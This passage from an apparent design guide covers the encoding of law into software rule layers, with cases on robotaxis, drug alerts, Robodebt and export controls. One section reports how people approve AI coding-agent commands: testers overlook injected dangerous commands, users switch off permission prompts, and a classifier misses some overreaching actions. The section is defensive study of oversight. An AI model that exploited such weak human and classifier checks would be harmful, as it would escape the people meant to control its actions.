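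Builders can prevent the mistaken permission by not giving remote staff a button to grant it. To avoid the factual mistake, the company needs better evidence. A stricter rule would not help, because even a veto applies only when its conditions hold, and the worker's answer led the system to treat one of them as unmet.

A fix could start with the question put to the worker, which combined two questions. "No" might have meant that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off, and the log would not show which. "Which lights on this vehicle are flashing?" is harder to answer carelessly. The NTSB has not yet determined why the worker was wrong, and the four cars driving past may or may not have contributed.

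A single answer may also be too little evidence for such a dangerous action. Suppose, with invented figures, that the car's cameras indicate a 90% probability that the signals are on, and that a remote worker is right 99% of the time:

```
P(on | one "no")        = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99)     = 0.083
P(on | two workers, "no") = (0.9 × 0.01²) / (0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.99²) = 0.0009
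```

After one worker answers "no", the probability that the signals are on is still about 8%. If a second worker independently gives the same answer, it falls to about one in 1,100. That is still too high to pass the bus, because the probability must be below one in 10,000 if wrongly passing is 10,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, as assumed earlier. The car should therefore keep waiting until its own cameras also show that the lights are off, or until the bus moves.

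### A drug alert that delayed treatment

Unlike a single incident, an experiment can show what would have happened with a different kind of block. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania ran a randomised trial with 1,981 clinicians at two medical centres in Philadelphia from August 2006 to February 2007, and published the results in 2010.

The trial concerned warfarin, a blood thinner, and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic. Taken together, they can cause severe bleeding. In the test group, ordering one of the drugs for a patient taking the other triggered what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop". According to Penn Medicine, it blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both. The clinician had to call the pharmacy, according to IBTimes' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*.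 The control group kept the hospitals' usual procedure, which relied on pharmacists.

The researchers counted an alert as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the test group (57.2%) and 20 of 148 in the control group (13.5%).

After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients in the test group had waited too long for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. None came to harm. According to Penn Medicine, the same board had initially rejected the trial because the new alert seemed so certain to work that withholding it from the control group would be unethical.

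If the test group had responded like the control group, there would have been about 85 fewer successes, so the alert delayed one needed treatment for roughly every 21 additional orders it stopped. The trial did not measure how many of those orders would have caused bleeding, so it cannot show whether the benefit justified the delays. Its definition of success was also too generous, because it included cases where a clinician gave up on a drug that the patient needed. The operator of a legal rule layer likewise cannot judge a block by how many actions it stops, because some of those actions may have been ones that should have gone ahead.

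This rule was poorly suited to anything close to a veto because it has real exceptions. About 300 patients a year at the two hospitals were still receiving both drugs when the results came out, some for good reasons, such as HIV. After the trial, when someone ordered both drugs, a pharmacist called to discuss whether to change the prescription.

A similar block worked well for laboratory tests. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes an earlier study in which doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They phoned after only 3% of the alerts, and the change saved $183,586 in two years, not counting the doctors' time. Wrongly blocking a repeat test usually does little harm because the doctor already has a recent result, whereas a patient with an infection cannot wait for an antibiotic.

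Neither block was a veto, although medical researchers call both "hard stops". The review *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) uses the term for any alert that either prevents an action completely or requires a third party to release it. Reports that hard stops work in hospitals may therefore describe soft blocks. According to TechTarget, one study in that review suggested that staff accepted hard stops because the alerts were rare.

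### How often doctors dismiss warnings

Most drug-interaction alerts are much easier to dismiss than the one in Philadelphia, and doctors usually dismiss them. *Override rate of drug-drug interaction alerts in clinical decision support systems* (2024) combines 16 studies and puts the share of dismissed alerts at 90%. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) puts it at 79.8%, with individual studies ranging from 55.4% to 95.7%.

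These rates do not show that doctors are careless, because a doctor should dismiss nine alerts in ten if nine in ten are irrelevant to the patient. O'Sullivan and colleagues found that the share of inappropriate dismissals ranged from 3.2% in some hospitals to over 90% in others. The reasons that doctors entered explained little, since the most common were phrases such as "Will monitor". Only five of the 44 studies looked at what happened to patients. An operator's approval rate is just as ambiguous. If reviewers approve 90% of holds, they may be approving too easily, or the rules may be holding too many lawful actions.

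Besides wasting time, irrelevant alerts get clinicians into the habit of dismissing alerts, so they overlook the ones that matter, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes this as a shift from analysing each alert to reacting by rule of thumb. It cites a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift dismissed more of them, and reported being less vigilant, than nurses who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have worked on busier wards, which could explain part of the difference.

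### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents give the most direct evidence about how people authorise a machine's actions. Anthropic's agent Claude Code can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

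Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is expected. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

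In the staffing example, the machines sent reviewers 20 unlawful actions each day, and the reviewers released two of them. Reviewers who performed like these testers would release 17.

Anthropic also gave the same commands to a classifier, a program built on a language model that decides whether to block an action. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier had allowed:

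```
missed by the classifier                 = 1,053 − 937 = 116
of these, caught by the testers          = 6 (5%)
caught by the classifier or the testers  = 937 + 6 = 943 (89.6%)
```

A human check after the classifier would have raised the share of dangerous commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 dangerous commands it missed. The smaller gain suggests that people and software tended to miss the same commands. When two checkers find the same cases difficult, the second adds less than multiplying their error rates would suggest.

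Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's proposals, may explain part of the testers' performance. Alert fatigue leads people to ignore a machine's warnings. When an agent proposes a command and asks for approval, both tendencies lead people to click "approve". The study does not separate them, although the decline over a session suggests that fatigue or habit played a part.

Users were much more critical when Claude Code showed them a plan for a whole task, rejecting 39% of plans. They may often have rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because they saw a danger. Still, a plan gives users something to judge, and they see plans less often than commands. This is a reason to design a legal rule layer so that a person authorises a complete purchase once, instead of authorising the supplier, price and delivery separately.

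People who receive too many requests also turn them off. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the requests or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests switched off.

Since August 2026 the classifier has replaced most permission requests by default on several of Anthropic's plans. When it blocks a command, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to decide. A wrongful block therefore usually leads to one more attempt. In tests Anthropic describes, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

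In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. For example, a user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history. The Austin worker, by contrast, got the fact wrong but did not grant any permission. Logging the fact and the permission separately lets an operator see which one was wrong.

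The classifier should never approve some actions, such as sending confidential code to an outside address. Anthropic calls these "hard denies", but a user can still switch to another mode or run the command themselves. A hard deny therefore constrains the agent more than the user, and would not be enough for a legal veto.

### Weighing wrongful vetoes against careless releases

Where a doubtful rule could become either a veto or a soft block, builders can compare the expected costs. Let u be the share of stopped actions that are really unlawful, m the share of those that reviewers release by mistake, B the cost of blocking a lawful action and R the cost of releasing an unlawful one. For each stopped action:

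```
cost of a veto       = (1 − u) × B
cost of a soft block = u × m × R

the veto is cheaper if   R / B > (1 − u) / (u × m)
```

A veto does harm by blocking all the lawful actions, while a soft block does harm because reviewers release some unlawful ones. The formula omits the reviewers' time and the lawful actions they refuse, and counting either would favour the veto.

The table shows how many times worse an unlawful release has to be than a wrongful block before the veto is the cheaper choice.

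| Share of stopped actions that are unlawful | Reviewers miss 10% | Reviewers miss 86.4%, like the testers |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 490 times | 57 times |
| 50% | 10 times | 1.2 times |

Careless reviewers strengthen the case for a veto over a soft block, but the rule's precision, the share of stopped actions that are unlawful, matters even more. If only one stopped action in fifty is unlawful, a veto makes sense only when a breach would be far worse than a delay. If builders can refine the rule until half of the stopped actions are unlawful, a veto can be the better choice even when the difference in harm is much smaller.

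B depends on what else the machine can do. It is small for a coding agent that can try another command or a drone that can fly around a zone. It was large for the patients in Philadelphia, who had no substitute for their drug at the time. B can also fall on people who have no say in the design, so a company that counts only its own lost sales will set B too low.

The comparison applies only to doubts an operator must settle for itself. Builders can't use it to turn a clear legal veto into a soft block, and they can't code a veto just because they think an aviation authority or a court approves too much.

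### From trading floors and hospitals to law

A clearer warning would have helped the Citigroup trader, who did not want to sell 444 billion dollars' worth of shares and cancelled the orders after noticing the mistake. But people often want to do what a legal rule forbids, and a warning will not stop a manager who already knows that a cheap supplier lacks the required certificate. A soft block that enforces law therefore has to go to another person for authorisation, even if a well-designed warning would be enough to catch typing errors.

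Trading limits are also unusually easy to check, because the software compares two numbers. Some legal limits, such as spending thresholds and height ceilings for drones, can be checked the same way, so the success of Citigroup's hard blocks is relevant evidence for them. For a rule like the one on school buses, most of the difficulty is in establishing the facts, and builders can learn little about that from a trading system.

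Drug alerts are advice, and doctors who dismiss them usually have the authority to do so. Their override rates are therefore a poor guide to how a site owner or a court will respond to a request for authorisation. The treatment delays are more relevant, because software that blocks a lawful action can harm anyone who depends on that action.

North Carolina's STOP Act limits opioid prescriptions, and hospitals built these legal limits into their prescribing software. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina* reports interviews with administrators and prescribers. Some screens only explained the law, some asked the doctor to confirm compliance, and others warned that a prescription exceeded the limit. One administrator said that the alerts meant doctors "cannot prescribe for more than that". The software's treatment of the same law therefore ranged from providing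 information to something close to a veto. Interviews cannot show which version prevented more unlawful prescriptions, or whether any patient went without pain relief that the law allowed.

The figures for coding agents may also be a poor guide to legal authorisation. Claude Code's users approve work they requested themselves, so their approvals are closer to overrides than to authorisation by someone else. The paid testers had none of their own code at risk. A trained reviewer who is legally responsible for the decision may well catch more than 13.6% of dangerous actions. But the testers got worse as they handled more requests, and legal training does not prevent that effect. A judge has time to read two requests a week, but a compliance officer who receives two hundred a day will be tempted to approve the last hundred unread.

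## Testing whether the encoded law is correct

A legal rule layer can return a wrong verdict for three reasons, and each needs a different kind of test. The code may misstate the law, for example if a programmer counts a left-turn lane as a divider and lets robotaxis pass school buses on the other side of it. The code may be right but receive a wrong fact, as when the remote worker in Austin answered "No". Or the law may have no single answer, so two careful lawyers would encode the same provision differently.

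Maine's overtime statute was an example of the last problem. A list in it lacked a comma, which left it unclear whether a dairy's drivers had a right to overtime pay. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) reports that the missing comma decided the appeal in 2017 and that the dairy settled with its drivers for $5 million. Before that ruling, a programmer encoding the statute could have defended either reading.

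| Kind of error | Tests that find it | Tests that miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The code misstates the law | Cases whose verdict comes from a court or a lawyer; comparison of two independent encodings | Tests that the programmer wrote from the same misreading |
| The facts are wrong | Recorded sensor data with known facts; trials on the road; monitoring after release | Any test in which someone types in the facts |
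| The law has no single answer | Comparison of two encodings, if the coders still disagree after explaining their reasons | Automatic checks of one encoding, which can be free of contradictions under either reading |

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

Even a speed limit leaves room for interpretation. In an experiment presented in 2013, Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Greg Conti asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement. Each programmer received the same driving data, with exact figures for the car's speed and the limit, and wrote a program that counted violations and issued tickets. The programs issued anywhere from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

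The data was identical, so factual errors cannot explain the differences. Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013) reports that the researchers attributed the differences to the assumptions and legal interpretations the programmers had to make, such as whether to punish every violation or tolerate small ones.

A short invented drive shows how this happens. The limit is 50 km/h, and the car records its speed once a second:

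```
49  52  53  52  49  51  54  50
```

Four programmers could each say that they had encoded the same 50 km/h speed limit, yet their programs would issue different numbers of tickets for the same journey. A program that issues a ticket for each reading above 50 km/h issues five, one that counts each unbroken spell of speeding issues two, one that allows a single ticket per journey issues one, and one that tolerates an excess of 5 km/h issues none.

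A robotaxi avoids part of this problem because it only has to determine whether a proposed speed is lawful, not how many offences a journey contains. Someone still has to decide how much tolerance to allow, and that should not be left to whoever writes the code. Shay and colleagues warned against outsourcing the coding of law because details that look minor need a decision by someone with authority to make rules. When they asked the programmers whether they would like to drive on roads policed by their own programs, the programmers said no, though one said she would if she could build in an exception for herself.

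### Lawyers encoding the same statute

People with legal training also encode the same law differently. In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia encoded four sections of the Copyright Act 1968, which let people use protected works for purposes such as research, criticism, parody and news reporting. They wrote in defeasible deontic logic, the notation used earlier for the school bus rule. Each had up to seven and a half hours and could not talk to the others. On average, their encodings were 4.27% similar.

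The following week the coders met for two hours to agree on names and definitions for the key terms, then separately encoded three other sections. The similarity rose to 57.64%. The meeting may not explain the whole increase, since the sections were different and the coders had another week of practice.

These percentages are also a poor measure of how far the coders disagreed on the law. They compare the written form of the code, so two people who give the same condition different names appear to disagree. After the meeting, the three coders still interpreted the law differently, and only a legal review could settle those differences.

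*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) tested a stricter method with two groups of four people, on the same seven sections plus one more. Coders split each sentence into parts such as subject, predicate and object, then combine those parts in a fixed order to name the conditions. They then mark the duties and permissions, write if-then rules, and translate the rules into logic. Comparison with the earlier experiment suggests a significant improvement.

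However, coders can agree and still be wrong, and the paper's worked example seems to contain such a mistake. Section 31 of the Act defines copyright "unless the contrary intention appears", a standard phrase meaning that the word may have a different meaning elsewhere in the Act. The example encodes the phrase as a rule that no copyright exists in the work if a contrary intention appears. Eight people could all have followed the method perfectly and still written that rule.

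Builders of a legal rule layer learn more from comparing what two encodings decide than from comparing how they are written. They can run both on the same 1,000 invented cases. If the verdicts differ in 30, a lawyer has to examine those 30 cases instead of two programs. Some differences will come from mistakes, which the builders correct. Others will come from two defensible readings of the law, and the layer should hold those cases until the operator's lawyer has chosen a reading.

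Double coding is slow. According to anecdotal reports in the 2025 paper, a proficient coder encodes four to five pages of legal text a day, so a second encoding of a 100-page statute would take 20 to 25 working days. Most operators will want to reserve double coding for vetoes and for rules where a mistake could injure someone.

### Drafts by language models

A language model can produce a first draft for experts to correct. *Can Legislation Be Made Machine-Readable in PROLEG?* (2026) tried this with Article 6 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 6 lists the grounds on which an organisation may process personal data. PROLEG is a Prolog-based language for legal reasoning that records exceptions separately from general rules and can display its reasoning as a diagram.

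The researchers gave a customised version of ChatGPT-5 one prompt with five stages. The model looked for related provisions, combined them into a detailed rule, restated the rule in if-then form and wrote a Prolog program, which the researchers could convert into PROLEG. Legal experts checked the if-then rules, PROLEG experts checked the code, and a third team wrote cases to test it. In one case, a financial institution wanted to keep using a customer's data after the customer withdrew consent. The program correctly found this unlawful.

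The drafts reproduced much of the article's structure, but the legal experts found errors of meaning in them:

- The model wrote that consent is not freely given if a service depends on consent that the contract does not require. Under the GDPR, this is one consideration among several, and a matter of degree.
- Before a contract exists, a company may process a person's data for steps that the person has requested. A draft rule on when such processing is unlawful omitted the question of who had made the request.
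- The model limited a person's "vital interests" to life and physical integrity, although the experts thought that the term could also cover property.
- It added a condition about an "EU legal mandate" that does not appear in the article.

In a legal rule layer, the narrow reading of "vital interests" would stop processing that the law may allow, while the missing condition about the request could let a company process data on its own initiative. All the drafts read like plausible law, so a programmer without legal training would probably have accepted them.

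The study covered one article and one prompt and did not measure how often errors occurred. Rerunning the prompt produced slightly different related provisions. Builders can therefore generate several drafts and have a lawyer check where they differ, though this would miss any error common to all the drafts.

Wiles' study describes errors that went unnoticed in review. Wiles asked the January 2024 version of ChatGPT-4 to translate four short rules into Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about the world. After up to three rounds of correction per rule, Wiles accepted all four translations. Three were wrong, which Wiles discovered only while preparing the 2026 paper.

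Under one rule, people who are not wearing a tie, or who are blond, ought to leave the room. The program sent everybody out. It seemed to work because three of the model's four test cases were people who did have to leave. The fourth, Alice, wore a tie and was not blond, but nobody noticed that the program had sent her out too.

Another rule required a secretary to write down whatever the manager was obliged to do. For one test, the model wrote in a comment that no duty should arise because Dave was not a manager, but the program produced the duty anyway. An automatic comparison of the expected and actual results, in place of the comment, would have exposed the mistake at once.

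The last faulty translation checked whether a satellite was more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. It measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored height, so a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station counted as being in the same place. The same mistake in a drone's rules would stop lawful flights above the ceiling of a restricted zone.

Some of Wiles' own tests were wrong as well. In another example, which encoded a contract for a robot guard dog, the rules gave the right results in all five scenarios, but the original tests reported failures in three of them because they required every rule to return the same conclusion. A false alarm like this wastes time but is easy to notice, unlike the error about Alice, which produced no warning.

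Wiles tested one old model in one session and judged the results alone, so three errors in four should not be read as a failure rate for current models. The PROLEG study is better evidence that drafts need legal review, because it used a newer model and still found errors of meaning. Models can also write a second encoding or propose test cases, but the same model should not supply both the code and the expected verdicts, since one misreading could put the same error in both.

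### Robodebt

Code can also implement a rule correctly when the rule itself is unlawful. Australia's welfare agency used an automated system, known as Robodebt, to find people it had supposedly overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year, although the right to benefits depended on income in each fortnight.

Suppose someone earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of the year and lawfully claimed benefits while out of work in the second. Averaging gives an income of 1,000 dollars for each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing, so the system would report an overpayment. The government raised hundreds of thousands of wrong debts and settled a class action for more than 1.8 billion Australian dollars.

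Programmers who tested the system against its specification would have found the arithmetic correct, because the legal error was in the specification. A lawyer who worked out this one example from the statute would have found the error. The expected verdicts in a test should therefore come from the statute and court decisions, preferably worked out by a lawyer who did not help write the specification.

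### A test procedure

Builders can combine these methods into a procedure for each encoded rule:

1. Run cases that courts have decided, such as the one about Newton's drone ordinance, using the facts that the court found. Courts mostly see disputed cases, so these tests cover everyday situations poorly.
2. Add boundary cases just below, exactly at and just above every number, date and zone limit.
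3. Add pairs of cases that differ in one fact. The verdict should change if the fact matters in law and stay the same if it does not.
4. Have a second person encode the riskiest rules without seeing the first version, and compare the verdicts.
5. Have a lawyer sign off the expected verdicts, the chosen interpretations and the remaining doubts, for a stated version of the rule. A lawyer can do this without reading the code.
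6. Use software to search for rules that contradict each other.
7. Monitor the verdicts after release, and turn every wrong one into a new test.

The following table lists test cases for an invented rule that vehicles must not exceed 50 km/h, or 30 km/h in a marked school zone between 7:00 and 9:00 on school days.

| Test | Proposed speed | Situation | Expected verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
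| 1 | 50 km/h | Outside the zone | Allow | The speed equals the limit |
| 2 | 51 km/h | Outside the zone | Deny | The speed is above the limit |
| 3 | 50 km/h | In the zone, 8:00, school day | Deny | The lower limit applies |
| 4 | 50 km/h | In the zone, 8:00, public holiday | Allow | The lower limit does not apply |
| 5 | 50 km/h | In the zone, exactly 9:00, school day | Hold | The text does not settle whether 9:00 is included |
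| 6 | 50 km/h | Perhaps in the zone, 8:00, school day | Hold | The car's position could change the verdict |
| 7 | 30 km/h | Perhaps in the zone, 8:00, school day | Allow | The speed is lawful in either place |

Tests 1 and 2 form a pair, as do tests 3 and 4. The holds in tests 5 and 6 need not delay the car, because the planner can propose 30 km/h instead. A lawyer should still settle the question about 9:00, so that the doubt does not recur every school day.

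The builders can check the tests by planting errors in the code. Changing "faster than 50" to "50 or faster" should make test 1 fail, and deleting the condition about school days should make test 4 fail. If no test detects a planted error, a case is missing. The builders should also run the tests on a program that always gives the same verdict, since such a program passed three of the four tests in Wiles' first example.

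All seven tests use facts that somebody typed in. A car whose speed sensor reads 2 km/h too low would pass them all and then drive at 52 km/h while the sensor showed 50. Only tests with real sensors can find that error.

The search for contradictions looks for facts under which two rules require opposite actions and neither rule is stronger. It can start from rules such as these:

```
STAY:      bus_stopped ∧ signal_on      ⇒  O ¬move_forward
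MAKE WAY:  impeding_priority_vehicle    ⇒  O move_forward
```

Under STAY, a car must not move forward past a stopped school bus whose signal is on. Under MAKE WAY, it must move if it is blocking a vehicle with priority, such as a bus. Both rules apply if the car concludes that it is blocking the school bus. Software can find this combination even if nobody has thought of it, and a lawyer can then add `STAY > MAKE WAY`. The search compares the rules only with each other, so it would not have detected the error in Robodebt.

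### Waymo's recall of 3,067 robotaxis

Waymo's robotaxis ran into a conflict of this kind in the autumn of 2025. Cars that had stopped for a school bus, or were about to, drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. The cars had a feature that kept them from impeding priority vehicles, including school buses. It sometimes classed a car waiting for a bus as an obstruction and made it move off.

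The feature already existed, but the problem appeared only after a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. Based on the new predictions, cars calculated that they were impeding someone. An operator therefore has to repeat its legal tests after every change to the software that supplies the facts, even if no rule has changed.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October. After validating a fix, the company installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, so that moving out of the way no longer took precedence over waiting for the bus. In December it filed recall 25E-084 for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations connected with the fault and no collisions.

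Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, said that after the updates Waymo's cars performed better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). The law sets a higher standard. Five human drivers passed the bus in the Austin incident of January 2026, so a robotaxi could do better than they did and still break the law.

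In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate. NHTSA said it did so because "a majority of incidents occurred after" the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

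The query does not show that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and the query came almost a year after it. If, to use invented figures, there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix and 24 in the 40 school weeks after it, most incidents would have come after the fix, but the weekly rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.6. To judge the fix, investigators need the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus and the cause of each violation.

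Waymo's reply also leaves questions open. A car can pass a bus illegally without being cited, as happened in the first event Waymo linked to the fault. The months since March also include the summer holidays.

At least one later incident, in Austin in January, had a different immediate cause. The remote worker gave a wrong answer, which the new priority between two rules could not have prevented. A corrected rule can pass every desk test while the car still breaks the law, so the rule also needs testing on the road.

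### How much driving is enough

A few weeks without a violation may be weak evidence. If p is the probability of a violation at each encounter with a stopped school bus, and encounters are independent, the number n that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one violation is:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05    so    n ≈ 3 / p

for p = 1/10,000:   n ≈ 30,000
```

A company needs about 30,000 encounters without a violation to show with reasonable confidence that violations are rarer than one in 10,000. A fleet that meets 500 stopped school buses a day would need 60 school days.

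Replaying recorded encounters through the new software is faster, but the people and vehicles in a recording cannot react if the car behaves differently. While it collects evidence, the company can reduce the risk by keeping its cars off the road at the most dangerous times. The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m., according to KSAT.

The company also has to count violations from a source other than the cars' own logs, because a car that fails to recognise that a bus has its signal on will log the journey as lawful. The NTSB notes that the bus in the January incident carried cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. Operators can compare such recordings with the verdicts their cars returned at the same moment.

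The Austin district's records also show why the date of a fix has to be precise. The district's lawyer complained that five of 19 violations had occurred after Waymo's reassuring letter of 5 November 2025, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But installation of the fix began that day and took until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have been running the old software. Without the software version for each incident, nobody can tell whether a violation happened despite the fix or before the car received it.

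Incidents also supply test cases that nobody thought of beforehand. In November 2026, Waymo filed another recall after a collision in which a robotaxi followed a police officer's directions and then briefly lost its view of the officer, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Builders can turn this into two tests, one in which the officer stays visible and one in which a lorry blocks the view halfway through the manoeuvre. A lawyer and an engineer then have to decide what the car should do in the second case.

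## Keeping the encoded law current

An encoding that passes every test becomes wrong when the law it encodes changes, and nothing in the code shows that the law has changed. The operator therefore has to know what can change, where news of each change appears and how late that news may arrive. The timings in this table are rough.

| Event | Where the operator can find out | Realistic timing |
|---|---|---|
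| Amendment | Official gazette or register | Usually weeks or months before it applies, sometimes only days |
| Commencement of a law already passed | The law's own commencement clause | Known in advance, often by a year or more |
| Expiry | The end date in the provision | No new signal on the day |
| Suspension | The agency's notices | Sometimes only on the day it takes effect |
| Retroactive change | Official gazette | Always after the first acts it covers |
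| Court ruling | The court's website, legal news services | Hours for the judgment, weeks to work out its effect on the code |
| New guidance | The regulator's website | Days or weeks, because guidance often bypasses the gazette |
| Changed list or map | A data feed | Minutes to a day |

Each encoded rule needs a start date and, if it expires, an end date. Legal 500's *California Enacts New Emergency Response Requirements For Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturers* (2026) reports that California's governor signed SB 1246, a law on driverless cars, on 30 September 2026, but that most of it becomes operative only on 1 July 2028. The law includes rules on where remote drivers may be located. If a team encodes these rules now without a start date, its layer could block remote driving that is still lawful for 19 months.

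A court can change what a law requires without changing its text. The Bank Melli judgment left the text of the EU Blocking Statute unchanged, so software that only compares texts would have missed the ruling.

### The American rule on affiliates

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers US export controls, keeps the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to organisations on it. Until 2025, this requirement did not cover a subsidiary unless the list named it. The Affiliates Rule extended the requirement to foreign companies that are at least 50% owned by listed organisations. In a legal rule layer, the licence requirement is a soft block that only BIS can release.

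Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion* (2025) reports that the Affiliates Rule was in effect from 29 September to 9 November 2025. The US government then suspended it for a year as part of a trade truce with China, and has since extended the suspension.

| Date | Event | What the layer should do |
|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2025 | The rule takes effect, a day before its publication | Hold exports to affiliates |
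| 30 October | The Treasury Secretary announces a suspension in a television interview | Go on holding |
| 1 November | A White House fact sheet gives the start date | Go on holding, while the builders prepare the change |
| 10 November | The suspension takes effect and BIS files the notice | Stop holding |
| 12 November | The Federal Register, the official gazette, publishes the notice | No change |
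| 23 September 2026 | The Treasury Secretary announces that the truce will last until 10 January 2027 | Keep the rule's return set for 10 November |
| 5 November | BIS releases the text of an extension | Keep the date, while the builders prepare the change |
| 9 November | The Federal Register publishes the extension | Move the return to January |

An announcement is a reason to prepare an update, but it does not change the law. For more than six weeks in the autumn of 2026, exporters had an official's word that the truce would continue but no legal text extending the suspension of the BIS Affiliates Rule. National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) advised them during this time to assume that the rule might return. The text came only days before the suspension was due to end. A company that releases software every two weeks could easily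 have reactivated the rule in its system on 10 November and held exports that needed no licence.

Official publication can also come too late for a layer to rely on it alone. A layer that waited for the Federal Register of 12 November 2025 would have held exports for two days after the suspension began, although the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) had already put a pre-publication copy online. A layer that read only the online Code of Federal Regulations could have made a more serious error, allowing forbidden exports for weeks. ArentFox Schiff's *Was It a Bird, Was It a Plane?* (2025) notes that the government shut down before anyone could add the rule to the online code.

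Sources disagree even on the current end date. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) and Lowenstein Sandler's *BIS Rule Requiring Expanded Diligence Further Postponed Until January 2027* (2026) state that the suspension runs through 10 January 2027. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* states that the rule takes effect on that day. Under the first suspension, the rule was to return the day after the end date, which would now mean 11 January. An exporter's lawyer should settle the point from the notice itself. If it is still unsettled on 10 January, the layer can hold that day's exports, which would delay them by one day.

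### The two-date record

After a disputed export, the company has to show what the law required and what law its software was applying. A two-date record stores, for every verdict, the date for which a provision applied and the version the system held when it decided. The publication date is also worth storing, because it distinguishes the operator's delay in updating the system from the legislature's delay in publishing the law.

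Suppose a country requires a licence to export cameras worth more than a set threshold. Parliament lowers the threshold with effect from 1 March, and the operator loads the change three days late. Parliament then finds the new threshold too strict and replaces it with another, backdated to 1 March.

| Version | Licence needed above | Applies from | Published | Loaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | 1 January | 1 December | 15 December |
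| 2 | €8,000 | 1 March | 1 March | 4 March |
| 3 | €9,000 | 1 March | 20 March | 21 March |

The company's software agent proposes three exports in March, none of them with a licence. For each one, the record can answer three questions:

```
held      = the version the layer had loaded at the time of the act
published = the version for that date, by what was published at the time
governing = the version for that date, by what is published today
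```

| Proposed export | Version held | Version published | Version governing today |
|---|---|---|---|
| €8,500 on 2 March | 1: allow | 2: licence needed | 3: no licence needed |
| €9,500 on 2 March | 1: allow | 2: licence needed | 3: licence needed |
| €8,500 on 10 March | 2: hold | 2: licence needed | 3: no licence needed |

The agent sent both shipments on 2 March because the layer still contained version 1. Both shipments broke the published law. Parliament has since made the €8,500 shipment lawful, but the late update is still a fault that the operator should correct. The €9,500 shipment needed a licence under either new version, so it remains a breach. The layer correctly held the export on 10 March, even though no licence turned out to be necessary.

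If the builders had overwritten €10,000 with €8,000 and then with €9,000, the log would contain two allows and a hold that nobody could explain. They should therefore keep every old version when they add a new one. When a change is backdated, the software can also search the log for acts that would now get a different verdict and send the list to a lawyer.

No layer can apply a rule before it is published. Human rights law generally forbids punishing someone for an act that was not an offence at the time, but backdated taxes, fees and licence conditions may still cost the company money. The design by Blycha and colleagues lets a contract include a "legal context clause", which incorporates the legislation and court decisions in force at the time of each act. After a backdated change, the law "in force" at that time could mean the law as published then or as later amended, so the clause should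 specify which.

### What official feeds provide

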